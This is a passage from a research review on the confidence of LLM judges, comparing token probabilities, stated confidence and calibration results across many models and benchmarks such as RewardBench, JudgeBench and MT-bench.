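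A better explanation is that the verdict token follows text that already names a winner, so its probability reflects only the reasoning the judge happened to write. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.70 when it states its verdict first. When it writes its reasoning first, 70% of its samples favour A, and in each sample it gives the winner it has named a probability of 0.99. Its confidence appears to rise by almost 0.3, although its overall preference has hardly changed.

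*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in fact-checking. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b read the evidence for and against a claim, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Across 279 replies, the verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 replies, the model supported or refuted a claim that the benchmark labelled as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token only repeats a decision made earlier in the text.

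These probabilities did not predict much outside the reply. Xu also ran the same model on the same prompts through a different host, with both hosts set to choose the most likely token at each step. The verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims (22%). The model was fact-checking single claims, not comparing pairs, but a pairwise judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict writes that verdict in the same way.

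Reasoning can also justify greater confidence, since a judge that works through a calculation may find out which answer is correct. If confidence usually rose for this reason, accuracy would rise with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured both. To measure confidence, they placed the verdict options on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over that scale, where a smaller value means a more confident judge. With only two options, a standard deviation of 0.331 would correspond to a probability of about 0.87 for the favoured answer, 0.065 to about 0.996, and 0.002 to more than 0.99999.

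| Judge and dataset | Spread, verdict only | Spread, reasoning first | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o, MT-bench | 0.114 | 0.012 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-bench | 0.331 | 0.186 | 76.5% | 80.0% |

The accuracies are calculated by combining the probabilities from both answer orders, and the MT-bench accuracies cover only pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. Reasoning narrowed the spread. It also raised accuracy in three cases and lowered it in one, the case where the spread narrowed by far the most proportionally. When these judges and two others scored the answers instead of naming a winner, they were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

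Wang, Zhang and Choi call this narrowing "sharpening" and argue that it discards useful information. Their evidence is the gain from using a judge's full probabilities instead of only its top verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B, that gain was 13.5 percentage points without reasoning and 3.8 with it on MT-bench, and 9.7 and 5.3 on RewardBench. For GPT-4o, it was one point or less in all four cases, so the lost information seems to matter mainly for weaker judges.

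Some judges don't begin with a verdict, so reading their verdict before they have written anything can mislead. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on under 3%. In these cases, the letter probabilities at the first token mostly favor whichever answer came first. On the 924 pairs where a judge did not start with a verdict, swapping the answers flipped this forced reading 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdicts the judges went on to write. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would probably miss the problem.

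Leaving out the reasoning can also make the verdicts worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when the prompt forbade an explanation. On its harder questions, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models held steady or improved slightly. For many judges, then, reasoning first improves the verdict but makes its token probability less informative.

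### Answers from the judge's own family

Xie and colleagues also claim that judges are more confident about answers from their own model family. Their main example is Llama-2-70B, whose confidence when scoring Llama-2-7B's answers on MT-bench averaged 0.953, against 0.594 for the other five general-purpose judges. The gap was smaller in pairwise comparisons where the judge gave its verdict first (0.908 against 0.775). They suggest that related models share training data and phrasing, so the answers are familiar to the judge and it favours them.

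Only one judge, Llama-2-70B, shows the effect. All the answers in these experiments came from Llama 2, so the judge's high probabilities could reflect either a preference for Llama 2 answers or a general tendency to give high probabilities. The agreement between token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs doesn't show which, because all three involve the same judge and the same answers. Llama-3-70B, which is more closely related to Llama 2 than GPT-4o or Qwen2 is, averaged 0.791, about the same as the six-judge mean.

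Llama-2-70B's lead in confidence also depends on the prompt. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, it ranked second of the six on MT-bench and fourth on the PandaLM test set, where GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-72B were both more confident.

Xie and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this claim. Their Olympic 2024 test set has 220 pairs of answers to questions about the Paris Olympics. The answers came from Gemma, InternLM, Qwen2 and Mistral models, none of them related to Llama 2. When the judges reasoned first, Llama-2-70B's confidence was 0.019 above the six-judge average on MT-bench and 0.004 below it on Olympic 2024. This fits the claim, but on the PandaLM test set, where the answers did come from Llama 2, its confidence was only about 0.003 above the average. The questions also differed between test sets, and because every judge's confidence was above 0.92, a family effect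 would be hard to detect.

Testing whether judges are more confident about answers from their own model family would require several judges and answers from each judge's family. For example, the test could check whether a Llama judge's confidence rises more from Qwen answers to Llama answers than a Qwen judge's does on the same questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* doesn't run this test, but its comparison of Gemini answers doesn't support the claim either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent across runs than Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it was judging answers from its own family.

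Xie and colleagues also suggest that reasoning before scoring reduces self-preference, because Llama-2-70B's average score for the Llama-2-7B answers on MT-bench fell from 7.875 to 6.775. But all the other general-purpose judges scored the answers lower too, and the averages for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o mini fell by 0.975 and 0.925, nearly as much as Llama-2-70B's 1.100. The PandaLM test set provides better evidence, since Llama-2-70B's score fell by 0.959 and no other judge's fell by more than 0.412.

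### Higher confidence and better judging

A higher average confidence does not show that a judge is better. On Olympic 2024, where three experts labelled the pairs, all eight judges that reasoned first had average confidences between 0.965 and 0.986. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.515 for Prometheus2-7B to 0.678 for GPT-4o, although the two had nearly equal confidences of 0.971 and 0.968. Llama-3-70B was more confident than GPT-4o, at 0.981, but scored only 0.542. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy mostly rose with confidence within a single judge, but this does not help in choosing between judges.

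Low confidence is not necessarily a fault. The two Llama 2 chatbots are similar, and many of their answers may be about equally good. For such a pair of answers, a confidence of 0.6 may be accurate and 0.95 may be too high. Xie and colleagues, however, describe GPT-4o's low averages as a struggle with stability, despite its strength on other tasks.

Current models can be confident even when they have almost no ability to judge the task. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 general chatbot replies contained false or unsupported statements, without giving them a reference to check against. GPT-5.4 had an average confidence of 0.96 and matched the human labels 56.0% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini had 0.94 and 54.0%, and JEV had 0.91 and 53.5%. The more confident judges were slightly more accurate, but all three were close to chance, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about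 40 percentage points.

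## Are confident verdicts more often right?

Most judges' high-confidence verdicts are right more often than their low-confidence ones. But confidence is often far higher than accuracy, and at least one strong recent judge makes most of its mistakes at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

Xie and colleagues measured the accuracy of six LLM judges at different confidence levels on the 220 pairs of Olympic 2024. To label each pair, two human annotators picked the better answer, and a third settled any disagreement. The judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

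| Judge | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.625 | 0.721 | 0.986 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.364 | 0.680 | 0.981 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.579 | 0.973 |
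| Qwen2-72B | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.978 |

Every judge was most accurate in its top confidence range. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, was 25.0% when its confidence was between 0.2 and 0.4, and 68.4% when its confidence was 0.8 or higher.

Few verdicts fall in the low confidence ranges, though. Xie and colleagues don't report how many, but the average confidence sets a limit. A verdict below 0.8 is at least 0.2 short of full confidence, and GPT-4o averaged 0.968, so at most 16% of its verdicts could have been below 0.8. For GPT-4o mini, the limit is 7%. By the same arithmetic, discarding every verdict below 0.8 would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

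Many accuracies in the low-confidence ranges are well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties may explain this, because Xie and colleagues' standard reasoning-first prompt allows a tie but none of the labels are ties, so a tie verdict would always count as wrong. Verdicts in the lowest range, below 0.2, probably come from replies that strayed from the expected format, because a judge that always writes its most likely token can give that token such a low probability only if the probability is spread over at least six tokens.

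Confidence therefore ranks verdicts partly correctly, but its level is far too high. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 0.968 overall, so it averaged at least that in its top range, where GPT-4o was right 68.4% of the time. The gap is at least 28 percentage points for GPT-4o and at least 39 for Llama-2-70B. Disagreement among people can't explain gaps this large, because the annotators agreed on 97% of these pairs, after the removal of those they all found poor or too hard to judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap. When token probabilities for one answer averaged 0.98, that answer won 61% of the time.

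### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports calibration errors for 14 models on JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness, not human preference. The researchers obtained confidence in three ways:

- The model gave a verdict, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then an explanation.
- The model judged each pair ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the share of runs that backed the majority verdict served as the confidence.
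- For eight of the models, the researchers also used the verdict-token probability, renormalised over the two answers.

The accuracies in the table are those from the first method.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.13 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 | |
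| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 0.27 | 0.18 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 0.31 | 0.15 | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.7% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.30 | 0.14 | |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
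| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence. For stated confidence, this sum is about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 82% and 95% for the other 13 judges. The accuracies of those 13 range from 20% to 77%, so the weak judges were about as confident as the strong ones.

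Six of the judges have an accuracy below 50%, which is strange for a choice between two answers. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored the verdicts, but they may have counted a verdict as right only when the judge picked the correct answer in both orders. Li and colleagues tested some of the same models on the same pairs and found that GPT-4.1 was right on 71.7% of pairs in one order and 58.3% in both. Its 63.1% in the table is closer to the second figure. GPT-4.1 mini's 55.7% in the table is also closer to the 52.3% they found for both orders than to the 64.0% for one.

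If a verdict counted as correct only when the judge was right in both orders, some of the overconfidence comes from the scoring. A judge that tossed a coin each time and reported a confidence of 0.5 would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so its ECE would be 0.25.

The paper also introduces a measure called the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with extreme confidence. By default, these are verdicts within 10 points of 0 or 100. If $a$ is the accuracy of these verdicts and $c$ is the percentage of all verdicts that they make up, then

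$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,a-0.5} - 1\right) \times c$$

A judge's score rises both when it is confident more often and when its confident verdicts are more often right, so the score can favour overconfidence. A judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.95 and got 75% right would score 28.4. A judge that gave 0.95 to only 40% of its verdicts, and got all of those right, would score 25.9, although its confident verdicts are much safer to act on.

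The published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, and for several models they differ between two tables in the paper, apparently because rows were swapped. The accuracies behind the scores are more useful, and the next table shows them for the five models whose scores match in both tables. The confident group includes verdicts at 0.1 or below, but these should be rare when a judge is choosing between two answers.

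| Judge | Accuracy, all verdicts | Share of verdicts at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 38.0% | 83.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 59.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 2.0% | 42.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 88.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-4.1's stated confidence was informative, since its accuracy was 20 points higher among the verdicts where it stated the most confidence. Mistral-Nemo's was useless, because it stated high confidence in almost every verdict and those verdicts were no more accurate than the others. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is based on only seven verdicts.

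As a remedy, the researchers propose an "LLM-as-a-Fuser", another model that reads the question, both answers, and several judges' verdicts, confidences and explanations, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE 0.06, compared with 77.4% and 0.12 when the same model judged alone. A majority vote of the judges reached 80.0% and 0.11. The fuser correctly overruled the majority on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, which accounts for its whole gain over the vote.

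A simpler method, taking the majority of DeepSeek-R1's own ten runs, did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 85.4% and an ECE of 0.07. Only four of the twelve models tried as fusers beat the majority vote. As a fuser, GPT-4o overruled the vote wrongly on 112 pairs and correctly on 6, which left it no more accurate and worse calibrated than when it judged alone.

These results all concern hard questions with a correct answer. They are weak evidence of whether the same judges' confident verdicts would be likelier to match human preferences, which often depend on tone, detail or length.

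### Newer judges

Li and colleagues report more encouraging results for their 15 judges, which include the commercial judge JEV. Each judge gave a probability for each answer, with no ties allowed, and the higher probability served as its confidence. Most of the reasoning models ran at a low effort setting.

The RewardBench labels come from mixed sources, so a judge that matches them does not necessarily agree with people. The figures in the table come from showing each pair to the judge once.

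| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench | AUROC, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 0.865 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 90.9% | 0.873 | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.856 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 0.883 | 0.631 |
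| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 0.875 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.1% | 77.4% | 0.692 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | 0.793 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 74.3% | 0.840 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 87.5% | 72.3% | 0.867 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% | 0.698 | 0.599 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.9% | 71.1% | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 66.9% | 0.635 | 0.595 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | 0.628 | 0.538 |

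GPT-6 Astra's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones well on both benchmarks, while GPT-4.1 mini's was barely better than chance on JudgeBench. GPT-6 Astra made only 24 errors on JudgeBench, so its AUROC there has a standard error of about 0.04, and the top few judges are too close to rank. Qwen3.6's accuracies are low partly because many of its replies were invalid and counted as errors, but the AUROC excludes those replies.

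More accurate judges do not always have more informative confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87.4% of JudgeBench pairs, far more than JEV, but its confidence was less useful than JEV's for identifying wrong verdicts. A model whose confidence separates right from wrong verdicts well on one benchmark may not do so on another. Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.840 for this discrimination on RewardBench but 0.607 on JudgeBench. The three models with the lowest discrimination scores on JudgeBench ran without reasoning, but JEV also writes no reasoning and scored higher than several models that could reason.

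Calibration was also better than in the older study, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-6 Astra's ECE was 0.03 on RewardBench and 0.02 on JudgeBench, and no judge exceeded 0.07 on RewardBench or 0.14 on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1's ECE on JudgeBench was 0.14 here and 0.26 in the older study, and its higher accuracy here could account for most of that difference. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE was 0.14 here and 0.33 in the older study, but accuracy could account for less than half of that difference. The prompts also differed. One study asked for a probability for each answer, and the other asked for a single confidence score.

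The next table splits the verdicts of GPT-6 Astra and JEV at a confidence of 0.9. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other figures and the overall accuracies.

| Judge and benchmark | Share at 0.9 or above | Right at 0.9 or above | Right below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, RewardBench | 88% | 96.5% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, JudgeBench | 86% | 98.0% | 63% |
| JEV, RewardBench | 77% | 97.9% | 74% |
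| JEV, JudgeBench | 39% | 93.5% | 69% |

On these benchmarks, when either judge's confidence was 0.9 or more, its verdicts were right about as often as that confidence implies. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 3.5% of its confident verdicts on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench, while its less confident verdicts were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Even when few of a judge's confident verdicts are wrong, they can include many of its errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% of errors on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Someone who reviewed only its JudgeBench verdicts below 0.9 would miss about 30 of its 44 errors. The corresponding shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21% and 12% for JEV. But 61% of JEV's verdicts on JudgeBench fell below 0.9, and a reviewer would have to check all of those to catch the remaining errors.

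### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A judge's confidence partly measures how difficult the case is for any judge. Li and colleagues pooled the 1,850 pairs with 3,000 single answers from HaluEval, where the task is to decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. JEV was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of those where it was 1. GPT-6 Astra was right on 69.6% and 97.8% of the same two groups, so JEV's confidence also predicted another model's accuracy.

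When JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. Adding GPT-6 Astra as a second judge would therefore have caught almost none of JEV's most confident errors.

Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the labels. In a subset of 990 items, a member of the research team re-examined those that JEV or GPT-6 Astra got wrong, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Where another language model disagreed with that person, an author made the final decision. The table shows the outcome for the items that both judges had apparently got wrong.

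| Benchmark | Items both judges missed | Human sided with the judges | Human sided with the label | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| HaluEval | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong labels make an accurate judge look overconfident. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset, GPT-6 Astra had 32 apparent errors and an ECE of 0.123. With the labels corrected, it had 4 errors and an ECE of 0.010. JEV's ECE fell from 0.070 to 0.017, so GPT-6 Astra went from being worse calibrated than JEV to being better calibrated. Members of the research team corrected the labels, so this is not an independent check.

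JEV still does poorly on JudgeBench after the corrections. Of 69 pairs on which the two judges disagreed, the human sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one.

### When the worse answer looks better

JEV's confidence became less reliable when the worse answer was presented more impressively. Li and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that provides a better and a worse answer to each prompt in three styles: concise, detailed plain text and detailed text with formatting. Each judge compared every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one, in both orders, and so gave 9,000 verdicts. The benchmark's labels determine which answer counts as better, and in many pairs the worse answer contains a subtle error. The error rates in the table cover only verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

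| Which answer is more elaborate | JEV accuracy | JEV AUROC | JEV error rate | GPT-6 accuracy | GPT-6 AUROC | GPT-6 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 89.4% | 0.868 | 1.8% | 90.3% | 0.869 | 3.9% |
| Neither | 85.4% | 0.833 | 3.9% | 91.8% | 0.847 | 3.6% |
| The worse one | 76.6% | 0.750 | 10.0% | 90.1% | 0.855 | 4.9% |

When the worse answer was more elaborate, JEV's accuracy fell by 8.8 points compared with answers in matching styles, but its average confidence fell by only 2.4 points. Its AUROC fell too, and averaging its probabilities over both orders barely helped (0.76, against 0.84 for matching styles). GPT-6 Astra's accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, so this weakness affects only some judges' confidence.

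The effect also depended on the subject. On chat prompts, JEV's accuracy fell from 87.7% with matching styles to 68.2% when the worse answer was more elaborate. On harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, it fell only from 97.2% to 96.9%.

A weaker judge can be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Laya, an open-weight model that also returns only probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.354 on the pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. It gave 267 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above, and 241 of them were wrong.

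The type of task can also weaken the signal. In a later test on new pairs, JEV's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81 on questions from four sources covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. It was 0.57 on pairs from IFEval, which test whether an answer follows explicit formatting instructions.

### Prose without a reference

In Li and colleagues' test on chatbot replies, confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The three judges had nothing to check the replies against, and their confidence was high even though their accuracy was close to chance. The AUROCs were also at chance level (0.498 for JEV, 0.482 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.510 for GPT-5.4), so accepting only the most confident verdicts would not have helped.

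The same judges did better on summaries, where they could read the original document. All three matched about 69% to 70% of the labels, but the AUROC was 0.689 for JEV, 0.722 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.453 for GPT-4.1 mini. The replies and summaries also differed in content and in the source of their labels, so access to the original may not be the only reason for the difference.

Both tests used single texts, not pairs, and a second answer might give a judge useful evidence. Human annotators labeled the chatbot replies, and Li and colleagues didn't recheck those labels as they did the ones for the short HaluEval answers, so labeling errors could explain some of the failure. Still, a judge may report a confidence above 0.9 when it has no way to verify a claim.

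### Agreement with people

Confidence seems to be a weaker guide to human preferences than to correctness. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) allows a rough comparison because it reports results for the same judge on both kinds of task. The judge verified answers to exam questions, and it chose between two answers in MENLO, a multilingual dataset with human preference labels.

| JEV's verdicts with a confidence of | Right, checking exam answers | Right, choosing between two answers |
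|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 94.9% | 78.7% |
| 0.95 or more | 99.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy rose with confidence on both tasks, but confidence of at least 0.95 was justified only for exam answers. On the pairs, confidence that high overstated agreement with people by more than 8 points, even though only 38% of pairs reached that level. The tasks differ in more than their labels, so human disagreement may explain only part of the gap.

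There is some evidence that a recent LLM judge is less confident when people disagree, as a good judge should be. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the researchers and gpt-6-luna judged the same 204 comparisons. The two researchers agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the model's confidence was lowest and on 82% of those where it was highest.

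Accurate probabilities would produce that 82%. The highest probability the model could give was 0.9, and two people who each independently choose the favourite with that probability agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The model's confidence therefore seems to reflect how clear-cut a comparison is for people. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparisons concerned the preferences of particular kinds of students, and the two researchers answered in their place.

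Confidence on a coarse scale can also be informative, but mainly at the top of the scale. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the judge's confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance. The judge's confidence was 5 in most cases, and in those it agreed with the annotators 94.6% of the time when their confidence was 4 and 97.0% of the time when theirs was also 5. Its agreement was much lower when the annotators were unsure.

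A rating of 4 was less useful, since the judge then agreed moderately with annotators who had low confidence but only at chance level with those who had high confidence. The five-point scale therefore worked more like a yes-or-no signal. Judging similarity between stories is also a narrower task than judging which answer is better, so agreement this high may not carry over to ordinary preferences.

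When a weak judge is more confident, its verdicts may not agree with human votes more often. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers measured confidence with Simulated Annotators, a method in which the judge imitates several human annotators and its confidence is how much they agree with each other. As the researchers raised the confidence threshold, agreement with the human votes did not rise steadily. It did rise steadily on the same data when they used their own method, which trains a separate estimator of confidence.

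## Is a stated number better than a token probability?

Neither is better for every judge. In tests on pairs, stated confidence has usually been closer than token probability to the judge's actual accuracy. The better measure for telling right verdicts from wrong ones varies, and may depend on whether the judge reasons before it decides.

### The older case for token probabilities

Until recently, the standard advice was to use token probabilities. Hsiao traces this advice partly to G-Eval, a 2023 scoring method. Its developers noticed that models asked to rate a text from 1 to 5 keep writing the same few numbers, so they took the average of all five ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives one text a 4 with probability 0.60 and a 5 with probability 0.40, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 5 with probability 0.05, it writes "4" both times, but the averages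 are 4.40 and 4.05. Stated confidence has the same weakness, because models favour round numbers. Several studies also found that it was too high. Most of this evidence comes from models released before 2025.

The evidence Kim and Kang cite is mixed. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token-based estimates in a 2023 study of question answering, but token probabilities did better on less common questions in a 2024 study.

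Badshah and colleagues compared the verdict-token probability with a confidence number that the judge stated when asked, using the same pairwise verdicts for both. Four open-weight judges each chose between two answers, without explaining their choice, on 2,000 pairs from each of MT-bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The table averages the results over the three benchmarks.

| Judge | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated |
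|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.222 | 0.134 | 0.698 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.713 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.746 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.138 | 0.076 | 0.743 | 0.480 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, and tied in one. But its AUROC never rose above 0.502, so it was almost no help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

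The token probabilities were more overconfident than the stated numbers but much more useful for choosing which verdicts to accept. But all four judges date from 2024, and newer judges can state far more informative numbers. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.9.

### Asking for the probability that A is better

Eddie Landesberg reached the opposite conclusion in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, after trying three ways of obtaining confidence on 490 pairs:

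- The judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5 next to its choice.
- Landesberg read the token probabilities of "A" and "B" at a temperature of 1 and renormalised them.
- A separate prompt asked only for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that response A was better than response B.

The paper gives no calibration figures for the 1-to-5 ratings. For the other two methods, it groups the pairs by the probability given to A and reports how often A won.

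| Probability range for A | Average when asked directly | A won | Average token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

Stated probabilities differed from the win rate by 0.12 on average, and token probabilities by 0.27. Stated probabilities also separated the pairs better. A's win rate rose from 12% in the lowest range to 76% in the highest, compared with 31% to 61% for token probabilities.

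These averages weight each range equally, regardless of how many pairs it holds. Landesberg doesn't report the number of pairs in each range, but most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. Weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise the token probabilities' average gap above 0.27. The average for the directly asked probabilities could not exceed 0.23, their largest gap in any range. The directly asked probabilities would probably still have the smaller average gap, but how much smaller is uncertain. If a middle range held only 20 pairs, its win rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

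A more serious problem is that the two sets of probabilities may come from different judges. The paper's main judge, GPT-5, doesn't return token probabilities, and Landesberg doesn't name the model that did. If that model was weaker, some of the gap reflects the judge and not the method. The prompts differed too, since the one that asked for a choice allowed a tie and the one that asked for a probability didn't.

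The results also don't establish agreement with people. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, but Llama models wrote the answers, so visitors to the site probably never voted on them. The labels are numerical scores already stored with the data, and Landesberg does not describe them as human votes.

### Warning the judge about overconfidence

Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now better than token probability for the newest commercial models, if the prompt is good. The study covers up to 18 models per task and adds two instructions to the confidence rubric described earlier. One tells the judge that it has been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and should look for reasons it might be wrong. The other tells the judge to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding.

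Ten of the models judged 2,700 examples from AggreFact, where the task is to decide whether a source document supports a claim. With both instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% according to a figure in the paper, and from 9.1% to 3.3% according to its main table. The measure is a version of ECE with equal numbers of examples in each bin. The error fell for all ten models, by 1.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

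Hsiao also tested the instructions separately. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for five older and five newer models. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracies on supported and unsupported claims.

| Instruction added | Calibration error, older | Calibration error, newer | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | -4.5 | -3.6 | -0.7 | 0.0 |
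| Arguing both sides | 0.0 | +0.2 | -0.8 | +0.3 |
| Both | -4.5 | -3.1 | -1.8 | +0.7 |

All of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. Arguing both sides mainly led the judges to use more of the confidence scale, and on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 it made calibration about two points worse than the warning alone. The older models lost some accuracy as their calibration improved, but the newer ones did not. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", although it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in April and June 2025.

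This kind of warning lowers confidence, which helps only if the judge was overconfident. GPT-6 Astra's ECE was already 0.02 to 0.03 on Li and colleagues' pairs, so the same warning could make it underconfident.

None of these figures compares stated confidence with token probabilities, and no such comparison is possible for Claude. Hsiao compares the two only for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which rated news summaries that experts had also rated. The correlation between stated confidence and the expert ratings rose steadily from the oldest model to the newest, while the correlation for G-Eval, which uses token probabilities, fluctuated. In the two newest models, stated confidence also depended less than G-Eval on how much the experts agreed with each other.

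All four models come from one company, so this is a narrow basis for general advice. The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the difference between the two methods, because G-Eval asked for a rating while the other prompts asked for True or False and a confidence.

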